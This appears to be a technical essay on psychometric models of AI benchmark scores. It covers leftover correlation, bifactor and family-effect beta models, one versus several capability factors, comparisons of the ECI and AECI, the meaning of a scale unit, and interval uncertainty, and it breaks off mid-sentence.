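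A single factor fitted to these correlations by least squares has loadings of 0.89 on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.59 on the other three. About 70% of its variance comes from general capability and 30% from mathematical strength. An AI model with average general capability but mathematical strength one standard deviation above average would therefore score about half a standard deviation above average on the supposedly general factor.

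The leftover correlations are misleading. They are only 0.01 between the mathematics benchmarks, because the factor has absorbed what those benchmarks share. Between the other three they are 0.15, so an analyst would suspect local dependence among the benchmarks that share only general capability. Chen and colleagues give a related warning about statistical tests on pairs of questions. The null hypothesis of each test is that the fitted model holds for all the questions, so a significant result for one pair doesn't prove that the dependence lies within that pair.

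### How much correlation is left over

Measurements exist for questions within a benchmark, for questions across benchmarks and, indirectly, for related AI models.

In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted the three-parameter logistic model separately to five benchmarks, using answers from more than 3,000 AI models. After fitting, the average remaining correlation between questions was 0.004 on HellaSwag and 0.002 on GSM8K. About 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag and on ARC, a science test, had remaining correlations above 0.20, and the researchers attribute these to shared templates or topics.

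The averages are less reassuring than they look because they have to be close to zero when the ability estimate comes from the same answers. An AI model that scores above the curve on some questions must then score below it on others. The ability estimate also absorbs anything that raises or lowers an AI model's results on the whole benchmark, so such an effect is visible only when the estimate also uses other benchmarks.

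The precision φ measures that broader dependence. In a beta-binomial model, any two answers by the same AI model on the same benchmark have a leftover correlation of 1/(1+φ), which is 0.04 when φ is 24. Even this small correlation produces most of the scatter in scores on a long benchmark. A beta model of whole-benchmark scores therefore allows for dependence among the questions within each benchmark, but not for dependence between benchmarks.

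For questions drawn from several benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. Their data come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face tested more than 4,000 openly available AI models with six benchmarks. They drew small samples of questions from each benchmark 400 times and fitted several factor structures to the correlations between answers. The table gives a standard measure of misfit, roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the one that the structure implies:

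| Structure | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| One factor per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.215 |
| One general factor | 0.131 |
| General factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.113 |
| General factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.096 |

Psychometricians conventionally want a gap of at most 0.08, and every structure's gap is larger. Hardy and colleagues report that every structure underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate.

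They also refitted each structure after shuffling which question belonged to which benchmark. Adding unrelated benchmark factors to the general one reduced the gap by 0.018 with the real labels and by 0.006 with the shuffled ones, so about a third of the improvement came from having more parameters. Benchmark labels are evidently an incomplete guide to which questions depend on each other.

Including the size of the AI models as a covariate is far from enough to make their scores independent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found an average correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 0.48 after removing the part that size predicts. The second figure still includes differences in capability between AI models of the same size, so it is not local dependence in the strict sense.

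Hardy and colleagues also divided the variance in whole-benchmark scores among four characteristics: the benchmark, the AI model's architecture, the contributor who submitted it, and its deployment type, which covers tuning, merging and compression. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, the contributor for 9% and the architecture for 4%. Interactions between the benchmark and the other characteristics, which represent deviations that related AI models share on that benchmark, together accounted for 15%. Another 15% was unexplained.

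Taken at face value, these shares imply a leftover correlation of about 0.5 on a given benchmark between two AI models with the same architecture, contributor and deployment type. This figure is rough because the data are sparse for the more complicated interactions. The calculation also doesn't include a slope for each benchmark, so some of the interaction may reflect differences in how benchmarks respond to capability. But the figure suggests that related models add much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If the 35 scores on a benchmark came from seven families of five models, a leftover correlation of 0.5 within families would make them worth about 12 independent scores for estimating the benchmark's difficulty.

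No one appears to have published a table of leftover correlations for whole-benchmark scores under a one-factor beta model such as the ECI. Such a table would be hard to produce because so many scores are missing. If the scores in Ho and colleagues' dataset were spread at random, two typical benchmarks would have only about seven AI models in common, and a correlation based on seven AI models has a standard error of about 0.4. Popular benchmarks overlap more, but the correlations for most pairs would still be too uncertain to interpret individually.

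### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to add the leftover correlation to the statistical model:

logit μ_ij = α_j(C_i − D_j) + e_ij,

where the deviations e_ij of one AI model may correlate across benchmarks. With 38 benchmarks there are 703 such correlations, far too many for a sparse table, so an analyst could include only a few for obvious pairs such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Chen and colleagues describe a more exploratory method, the Markov random field, which represents the dependence between questions as a network of links. It can reveal groups that nobody had specified, but it also needs far more complete data than a typical benchmark table offers.

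A bifactor model handles whole groups at once. It gives each benchmark a loading on a general factor G and another on a factor S for its own group:

logit μ_ij = a_j G_i + s_j S_ik − b_j,

where k is the group that benchmark j belongs to, and the factors are independent of each other. In the example with seven mathematics benchmarks, this model has the right structure, so with enough data it would recover the loadings of 0.71 and 0.55. It also limits how much one subject can reveal about general capability. Unlimited mathematics benchmarks would determine an AI model's combination of general and mathematical strength exactly, but they would reduce the standard deviation of G only from 1 to 0.61.

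The groups must be known in advance, and each should contain at least three benchmarks, because two benchmarks have only one leftover covariance, which determines the product of their group loadings but not each loading separately. Educational testing has long used a similar method, the testlet model, for sets of questions about the same passage.

Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure with uncorrelated benchmark factors, although letting those factors correlate reproduced the observed correlations more closely. The simpler structure predicted held-out answers much better. It had a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen right answer above a wrong one, compared with 77% for the correlated version, which had evidently overfitted. The benchmark factors were hard to measure from the small samples of questions. Their reliability, the share of variance that is not noise, was above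 0.6 for IFEval and MATH but below 0.3 for the other four. A group factor can therefore be a useful correction to the general factor even when it is too noisy to report as a score.

The usual way to account for related AI models is to add a random effect, a term shared by all models in a family, with each family's term drawn from a common distribution. A family effect on capability accounts for models in the same family being similarly strong. A separate effect for each combination of family and benchmark is needed to account for shared deviations, such as a whole family's advantage on GSM8K.

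A drawback of family effects is that they pull an AI model's estimate towards those of its relatives. Hardy and colleagues' final analysis estimated general capability with contributor effects, size and deployment type as predictors. About 90% of the AI models in the leaderboard's top 10% stayed there, but only one from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. They interpret this as noise in the original ranking. Some of it may instead come from the pull towards relatives and AI models of similar size, which lowers the estimates of truly exceptional AI models as well as lucky ones.

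Weighting and pruning are cruder but simpler. An analyst can multiply each benchmark's contribution to the log-likelihood by 1/(1 + (n−1)ρ), where n is the size of its group. For an exact duplicate (n = 2, ρ = 1), both copies get a weight of one half, which restores the standard error of 0.31. Pruning gives one copy a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. Both methods require the analyst to judge which benchmarks belong together and how strongly they depend on each other. Pruning can also remove a benchmark that links old AI models to new ones, which is a serious loss when the table is sparse.

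### A beta model with family effects

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds family effects into a beta model and fits it to both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The data cover 285 AI models from 170 families and 12 benchmarks, six from each version. Only 98 AI models appear in both versions, so about two thirds of the pairs of AI model and benchmark have a score. The leaderboard gives every AI model the same questions in the same order, which removes much of the variation in test setup.

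The factor values of AI model i in family l are

θ_i = u_l + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(tokens) + β₃ log(size) log(tokens),

where size is the number of parameters and tokens measures the amount of training text. The family effect u_l has a normal distribution, and all the terms have one entry per factor. The expected score on benchmark j is

μ_ij = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) σ(λ_j·θ_i + b_j),

and the score follows a beta distribution with this mean and a separate precision φ_j for each benchmark. Cai and colleagues fix the guessing floor γ_j in advance, at 0.25 for four-option questions and 0 for open-ended ones. The variance depends on the whole expected score, so the model retains the noise from guessing. It has no ceiling below 1.

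Cai and colleagues used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, to choose the number of factors. The AIC improved sharply up to three factors and levelled off after four. It was best with six, but three of those six factors were highly correlated. They chose four because the AIC was nearly as good and the factors were easier to interpret.

They fixed the meaning of the factors with anchor benchmarks, each loading on only one factor. The anchors are MATH, IFEval, HellaSwag (everyday common sense) and BBH. The factors may correlate. GSM8K and MMLU load strongly on the mathematics factor, TruthfulQA on the IFEval factor, and ARC and Winogrande on the HellaSwag factor. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA load on the BBH factor. Two other sets of anchors gave similar patterns.

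Subject may not be the only reason these benchmarks group together. HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande all come from the first version of the leaderboard, and BBH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA all come from the second. Any difference between the versions, such as the prompts, could have strengthened the grouping. But differences between versions can't explain the links between MATH and GSM8K or between IFEval and TruthfulQA, because each of those pairs spans both versions.

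The scaling estimates differ by factor. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and one unit is the standard deviation between families. The last two columns convert the coefficients into the effect of a doubling, for an AI model with one billion parameters and one trillion training tokens:

| Factor | Coefficient of log size | Coefficient of log tokens | Doubling size | Doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
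| MATH | 0.432 (0.051) | 0.774 (0.086) | +0.30 | +0.54 |
| IFEval | 0.190 (0.055) | 0.324 (0.088) | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| HellaSwag | 0.840 (0.064) | 0.384 (0.076) | +0.58 | +0.27 |
| BBH | 0.656 (0.107) | 0.445 (0.154) | +0.45 | +0.31 |

More training text is associated mainly with better mathematics, and more parameters with better common sense. Instruction following depends least on either, which makes sense if developers add most of it after the main training run. It is also the only factor with a sizeable interaction between parameters and training text (0.154). Doubling the number of parameters raises instruction following by 0.13 with one trillion training tokens and by 0.38 with ten trillion.

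The formula is less believable when used to plan training. For a budget of about 1.6 × 10²² operations, its best allocation for mathematics is an AI model with 0.18 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the maximum that Cai and colleagues allow. For common sense, it is 17.8 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens. Because the formula has almost no interaction between parameters and tokens, the best allocation always favours the input with the larger coefficient, so the limits on the inputs determine the result.

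### What the family model assumes

Cai and colleagues assume that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on the score itself, given the AI model's latent abilities. This is weaker than the assumption in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* that every cell has the same chance of containing a result. Cai and colleagues' assumption allows stronger AI models to appear more often on the harder version of the leaderboard. But the missing scores form large blocks, because many AI models took only one version. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the AI models that took both versions may reduce the resulting bias but cannot rule it out.

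The statistical model assumes that, given the family effect, all scores in a family are independent across both benchmarks and AI models. The family effect acts only on the four factors, so the statistical model cannot represent a family's shared advantage on one particular benchmark. It also has no separate effect for each AI model, so two members of a family with the same size and number of tokens must have identical factor values. If one of them is better on every benchmark, the statistical model attributes its advantage to independent noise on each.

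The families are also defined narrowly, with an average of only 1.7 members. Cai and colleagues put a fine-tuned AI model in a different family from its base because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. LLaMA 3 and LLaMA 3 Instruct are therefore unrelated in the statistical model, and several edited versions of one Japanese Gemma 2 model count as separate families. Much of the dependence from shared base models remains, so the standard errors in the table above, which assume 170 independent families, are probably too small.

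Simulations by Cai and colleagues don't test this, because they generate independent families. Even so, some of the intervals were unreliable. Nominal 95% intervals for the scaling coefficients contained the true value between 91% and 100% of the time, but coverage was only 72% for one loading. For one intercept, coverage fell from 90% with 100 families to 73% with 150 and 53% with 200, which suggests a small bias that doesn't shrink as the intervals narrow. Cai and colleagues suspect computational difficulties.

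### Predicting AI models held out of the fit

Cai and colleagues test the model mainly by using it to predict a larger AI model's scores from smaller members of its family. They name ten held-out AI models, including Qwen-2-72B, Llama-3-70B and Gemma-2-9b, but give the number as eleven in a figure caption. For each test family, they also removed AI models derived from the test model at the same size, so that the predictions could not rely on close copies.

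Cai and colleagues computed 95% prediction intervals by drawing the parameters and the family effect from their estimated distributions and then drawing a score from the beta distribution. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed score, but the paper gives no exact rate. The ten named AI models have at most 96 observed scores in total, so about five misses would be normal. The intervals could therefore be well calibrated, somewhat too wide or somewhat too narrow.

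Most intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR were wide. Nearly all of the width came from the scatter in the beta distribution rather than from uncertainty about the parameters. Adding AI models to the table would therefore hardly narrow the intervals. Letting the precision depend on size and training tokens narrowed some intervals and widened others.

In a separate comparison, accounting for each AI model's family made point predictions more accurate. Predicting each benchmark from training compute alone gave an average error of 14.2 points out of 100, and adding an intercept for each family reduced it to 4.8. The four-factor beta model had an error of 7.1, so its advantages are its interpretable factors and intervals rather than its accuracy.

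The intervals also apply to one benchmark at a time. If an AI model is better than its family and size suggest, it will tend to score above its predictions on many benchmarks at once. The precision parameters can widen each interval to allow for this, but they can't represent the correlation between the prediction errors. If the errors on all 12 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the AI model's average error would be about 2.5 times what the independence assumption implies. An interval for its average score, or for any capability estimate that combines the benchmarks, would be far too narrow even if all 12 individual intervals were correct.

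## One capability factor or several

Most of the statistical models described so far give each AI model a value on a factor that researchers call general capability. A good fit alone doesn't justify that name. The full argument for it has four premises:

1. AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others.
2. One factor explains most of what the scores have in common.
3. The factor is a property of the AI models and doesn't depend on which benchmarks testers chose.
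4. Equal distances on the factor's scale mean equal differences in capability.

A ranking of AI models can do without the claim about distances, but a claim that progress has sped up cannot.

### Positive correlations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman inferred general intelligence from this pattern. AI models show it too. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found only positive correlations between benchmarks, with an average of 0.82. Epoch AI ranked AI models on each benchmark and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

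Some of those pairs may have had as few as five AI models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five AI models have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time, so a single high value is weak evidence. But chance produces negative correlations as often as positive ones, so it can't explain a median of 0.73.

The mixture of old and new AI models is a bigger problem, as Epoch AI acknowledges. An AI model from 2025 scores higher than one from 2019 on almost any test, so benchmarks with results for both will correlate strongly. In the comparison, results from the evaluation organisation METR run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench covers only AI models released since December 2024.

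Suppose a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks comes from a shared capability plus independent variation on each benchmark. In a group of AI models whose capabilities are half as spread out, the same independent variation would reduce the correlation to 0.40. The high correlations therefore show that AI models have improved on many benchmarks together over the years, but they are weaker evidence that one recent model's lead over another will carry over to other benchmarks.

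### How much one factor explains

The first factor studies of language models reached different conclusions. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reported a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of human intelligence. Ilić and Gignac thought the similarity of their tests might have inflated the figure, so they declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. The *ADELE technical blog* cites this conflict as an example of what happens when tests don't cover abilities broadly enough.

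Later studies mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 AI models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than those found in random data, supported a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer reports that the first principal component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 AI models, while Epoch AI found that it explained only about half in the data behind the ECI.

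These percentages are hard to compare, partly because they depend on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of n benchmarks correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for a share of

r + (1 − r)/n.

If every pair of benchmarks has correlation r = 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance with five benchmarks and 51% with 39. The range of release dates affects r, so a study that includes older AI models will usually find a stronger general factor.

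Some of the remaining variance is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component in the ECI data that was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its weights are positive on benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or carries out long tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on this component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

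The analysis used benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. It replaced each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar AI models. These averages contain less noise than real scores and repeat patterns already in the table, which may have affected the size of both components. Curvature near the ceiling can also look like a second factor, but it wouldn't explain why that factor separates developers. Ho and colleagues found a similar division between developers in the residuals of their one-factor fit.

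Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering make such differences easier to see. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI implied, and worse on mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general ECI.

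The differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. On a software benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the expected scores would be 55% for Astra and 45% for Fable 5.1 using the general values, but 45% and 60% using the software values.

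The domain indices cannot show how many factors there are, because Epoch AI takes their difficulties and slopes from the one-factor fit. Counting factors requires fitting a model with several factors at once.

### Four factors for AI models and people

The four-factor version of the ECI, finished around the start of September 2026, grew out of an attempt to place people on the same scale as AI models. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI almost perfectly but score near chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, and a single factor cannot produce both patterns.

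In this model, each test-taker has four abilities and each benchmark has four positive loadings. The expected score has the same form as in Cai and colleagues' beta model, including the fixed guessing floor.

The formula adds the abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If a benchmark depends equally on two abilities, with loadings of 1, an intercept of 0 and no guessing floor, a test-taker with values of 3 and −3 has an expected score of 0.50. If the benchmark required both abilities, multiplying a separate curve for each would be more realistic, and the expected score would be 0.045. The builders tried a version with multiplied curves, but the fit didn't converge. An intermediate version converged only under heavy constraints and predicted worse.

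With only 6% of the cells filled, the additive version also needed two ordering assumptions, one about groups of people and one about successive releases, before all runs produced the same set of factors. With only the first assumption, the runs produced two different sets. Runs of a three-factor version produced different sets even with both assumptions.

The builders named the four factors after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on them:

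| Factor | Defining benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, ARC (AI2), BoolQ |

The benchmarks that define the legacy factor have no results for recent AI models, so the factor may reflect when models were tested more than what the benchmarks measure.

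In leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each score from all the others, the four-factor version beat a one-factor version by about 1,000 ± 33, presumably in units of log probability, and a four-factor version without the two ordering assumptions by 107 ± 18. The gain over one factor is far too large to be chance, but the table includes nine groups of people, whose scores one factor can't fit. To accommodate them, a one-factor fit must raise the noise on the puzzle benchmarks, which worsens its predictions for AI models too. The comparison therefore rules out a single factor for people and AI models together. A fit without the human groups would show how much AI models alone gain from the extra factors.

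In four of the ten final runs, the human groups' estimated scores were on average 2.71 units lower on agentic capabilities, 1.58 higher on legacy question answering and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence than in the other six. The best AI models of August 2026 had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence according to those six runs, but not according to the four.

Cai and colleagues also chose four factors for their leaderboard data, but different ones, which they anchored on mathematics, instruction following, common sense and difficult reasoning. Each set reflects the benchmarks in its table, and neither is a general list of what AI models can do.

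### General capability or size?

Kearns raises a different objection in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns argues that ordinary factor models fail this standard because they ignore the size of the language models, and the dominant factor they find is largely a proxy for parameter count. Ilić and Gignac had also reported a link between their general factor and parameter count.

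Kearns also criticises observational scaling laws, which summarise benchmark scores with principal components and use those to predict performance on new tasks. Principal components make no allowance for measurement error, so they partly fit the noise in the benchmarks at hand. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. In outline, it sets

capability = effect of size + everything else about the AI model,
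score = loadings × capabilities + measurement error.

Kearns fitted the model to BIG-Bench Hard subtask results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The model did better than ordinary factor models on measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted benchmarks outside the fitted set more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

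That the dominant factor disappears is weaker evidence against general capability than it appears. If larger AI models are more capable because they are larger, a valid measure of capability should increase with size. Modeling the effect of size in a separate equation explains part of the general factor, but it doesn't show that the factor was spurious.

Model size explains only part of the correlation between subtasks, which fell on average from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. If size were equally related to every subtask, those figures would mean that it accounts for 31% of the variance in each, or about half of what the subtasks share. The other half could come from training data, training methods or anything else that helps on many subtasks at once. Kearns improved prediction over a method based on principal components, so we can't tell from that gain whether a one-factor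 beta model would have done worse.

### A shared ability or shared investment

Even if one factor dominates every table of benchmark scores, it might not be a single ability. Epoch AI's essay on the second component gives two possible explanations for the first. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires its own work, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them.

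The two worlds can produce identical scores. Write AI model i's strength on skill k as

s_ik = B_i + e_ik,

where e_ik is specific to the skill. B_i could be a single ability, or it could be the amount of work that the developer put into every skill. The equation is the same, so no factor analysis of the scores can separate them. An experiment could. If a developer trained an AI model on one skill alone and its results on unrelated tests rose, that would support the deep explanation.

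The essay treats Claude's profile as mild evidence for a contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though training on such data might still generalise well. It also suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they cannot have been trained for, but outsiders can't tell what would be unusual because they don't know what is in the training data.

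The difference matters mostly for prediction. If the general factor is contingent, it is an accurate summary as long as developers keep improving everything, but it could split into several factors if they began to specialise.

### Checks from outside the benchmark table

Comparing the factor with a separate measurement can help test whether it depends on the choice of benchmarks. METR estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ho and colleagues fitted a line predicting the logarithm of the time horizon from estimated capability, using about 60% of the models METR had tested. They kept the rest for validation and report an R² of 0.85.

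Most single benchmarks did worse than the general factor. The median was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten AI models. The general factor therefore contains information about long practical tasks that most single benchmarks lack. However, both quantities have risen steadily with release date, which weakens this result as it does the correlations between benchmarks. Comparing AI models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test.

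Anthropic made another comparison in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, against pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly an AI model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It doesn't include the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage, which trains AI models to solve problems and write code, among other things. The losses and AECI values below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article. The last column converts the capabilities in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper to the ECI scale:

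| AI model | Pretraining loss | AECI | 2025 capability as ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129.0 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 141.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 136.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal | 130 | 130 (anchor) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | for all three | 133 | 133.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude models | 140 | 139.8 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but a much lower AECI than o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation, so the disagreement between loss and the index is no reason to doubt the index. But it shows that "general capability" here means skill at the kinds of problems benchmarks contain. Ranking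 the models by how well they predict ordinary text would give a different order.

The last two columns are more direct evidence about whether the choice of benchmarks matters. Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to hundreds of internal and external benchmarks, while Ho and colleagues used 38. Both indices rank the seven AI models in the same order, and their values differ by at most 2.3 points. This is the best evidence so far that the factor does not depend on one particular set of benchmarks. But the two sets probably share many public benchmarks, and the indices agree less closely at the frontier, where Claude Fable 5.2 has 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch AI's.

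### What a unit means

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The scores alone can't support this, because the size of a unit also depends on the choice of the logistic link.

To see why, replace the ECI with a new scale H that doubles with every five points:

H = 2^((ECI − 130)/5).

An AI model at 130 has an H of 1, one at 150 has 16 and one at 170 has 256. Both steps are 20 points on the ECI, but on the new scale the first is 15 units and the second is 240. Now change the curve to match. If a benchmark has slope α and its difficulty on the new scale is H_D, the expected score becomes

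H^m / (H^m + H_D^m), where m = 5α / log 2

and log is the natural logarithm. With α = 0.21 and a difficulty of 150, both versions give expected scores of 1.5%, 50% and 98.5% for the three AI models. They agree in the same way for every AI model and every benchmark, so no set of scores could favour one over the other. Simplicity doesn't decide the matter either, because both curves have two parameters per benchmark.

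The same substitution works for any strictly increasing transformation. Only the order of the AI models and their expected scores stay the same. Requiring all benchmarks to follow a logistic curve fixes the scale, apart from its zero point and unit, but this is an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fitted about as well as the logistic curve, and it implies different distances near the ends.

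Comparing the ECI with METR's time horizon can give its unit a practical meaning. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The scale H above is therefore roughly proportional to the time horizon, and the ECI to its logarithm. Which of them is linear in capability depends on whether going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is as large an advance as going from one-week to two-week tasks, which cannot be determined from the benchmark scores.

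Claims about acceleration depend on the scale only in part. Epoch AI found that the best ECI value began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon accelerated by 40% that October. If H = h(C) for a smooth increasing function h, the chain rule gives

dH/dt = h′(C) × dC/dt.

Rescaling C to h(C) preserves a sudden 90% jump in the rate of progress, because h′(C) is the same just before and just after the break. It may not preserve a gradual acceleration, because a suitable h can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. With noisy values for a few leading AI models, a sudden break is hard to distinguish from a gradual acceleration. If the ECI were exactly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon, both measures should have accelerated by the same percentage in the same month, but the estimates differ by 50 percentage points and six months.

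The changing set of benchmarks is a separate problem that no choice of scale can fix. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reinforcement learning was improving fastest. They also have steeper slopes on average than older benchmarks, so they count for more in the fit. If they shifted the general factor towards those skills, the index would have accelerated even if progress across a fixed mix of skills had not. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and favour the same AI models, so the two accelerations are less independent than they look.

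## How uncertain the capability estimates are

An AI model's estimated capability would change if its testers used different questions, repeated the runs, changed the prompts, chose other benchmarks or fitted a different curve. An interval around the estimate reflects only the sources of error included in its calculation, so two 90% intervals can cover quite different sources of error.

### What each interval includes

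Suppose an AI model scores about 0.5 on seven benchmarks, each with 500 questions, a slope of 1 and a known difficulty. If the only error comes from which questions the benchmarks contain, the standard error of its estimated capability is 0.03. If its scores also scatter around the curve with a precision of 24, the standard error is 0.15. The smaller figure is appropriate for estimating how the AI model would do on new questions of the same seven kinds in the same setup, but it is about five times too small for a claim about general capability.

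Both figures are computed as if the difficulties were exact. Balkır and colleagues make the same assumption. They take the difficulties from an earlier calibration and compute the standard error from Fisher information. When their method ranked one AI model above another with confidence, the ranking matched the order on the full dataset 99% of the time. This check covers only the error from using a subset of the questions.

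A bootstrap interval includes only the uncertainty in what the analyst resamples and refits, so it captures the choice of benchmarks only if the analyst resamples whole benchmarks, not just the questions within them. A credible interval from a Bayesian fit, like those of the ECI, includes uncertainty about difficulties, slopes and noise. A prediction interval for a new score also includes the scatter of that score around its expected value. Suppose an AI model's expected score is 0.5 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and its capability relative to the difficulty has a standard error of 0.3. This contributes 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 to the standard deviation of the prediction, and scatter with a precision of 24 contributes 0.1. Together they give √(0.075² + 0.1²) = 0.125. More testing on other benchmarks can reduce only the 0.075.

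| Source of uncertainty | Standard error from question count | Bootstrap over benchmarks | Credible interval, beta model | Prediction interval, beta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeated runs | yes, with one attempt per question | yes | yes | yes |
| Test setup | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Difficulties and slopes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Choice of benchmarks | no | yes | in part | in part |
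| Choice of statistical model | no | no | no | no |

"In part" means that the beta model allows for individual benchmarks that happen to favour an AI model, but not for a set with too many benchmarks in one subject, because it treats the AI model's deviations on different benchmarks as independent. The table also assumes that setup effects differ between benchmarks. If a developer's testing software lowers an AI model's scores on every benchmark, all four intervals will be centred in the wrong place.

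A beta model combines the variation from questions, runs and setup into a single precision parameter. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) presents a hierarchical Bayesian framework for separating these sources, but it requires results from the separate runs and tasks, which public score tables rarely contain.

The last row is the hardest to fix. An interval from one statistical model doesn't reflect how a different clipping rule or response curve would have changed the estimate. A single run can also miss other solutions of the same statistical model. For example, four of the ten runs of the four-factor index settled on a different solution. The practical remedy is to refit under several reasonable choices and report how much the estimates change.

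### Differences and anchors

Most readers want to know whether one AI model is better than another, and for that they need the uncertainty of a difference:

Var(C_A − C_B) = Var(C_A) + Var(C_B) − 2 Cov(C_A, C_B).

Errors that affect two AI models equally cancel when one capability estimate is subtracted from the other. Balkır and colleagues leave out the covariance between the errors and compute the probability that model A is better than model B as Φ((C_A − C_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)), where C is a model's estimated capability, SE is the standard error of that estimate, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A's estimate is 1.5 ECI points above B's, and each has a 90% interval six points wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 1.8. The formula gives A a 72% chance of being better. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the chance is 86%.

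The size of that correlation depends on whether questions or subjects are resampled. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model, using the average of their scores on GSM8K and MMLU. When they resampled questions, the errors had a typical correlation of 0.46. GSM8K produced 91% of the variance because it has 1,319 questions to MMLU's 14,042, and the versions differed more in which GSM8K questions they got right than in which MMLU questions they did. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's subjects instead of its questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. At that correlation, the error in the difference between two versions' scores is much smaller than the error in a single score.

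Anchors can have the opposite effect. On the ECI, errors in the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, carry over to all the other AI models. Suppose every AI model's capability has an independent error with standard deviation s, in units that make the estimated gap between the anchors 20. For an AI model at position t = (ECI − 130)/20, the error after anchoring is approximately

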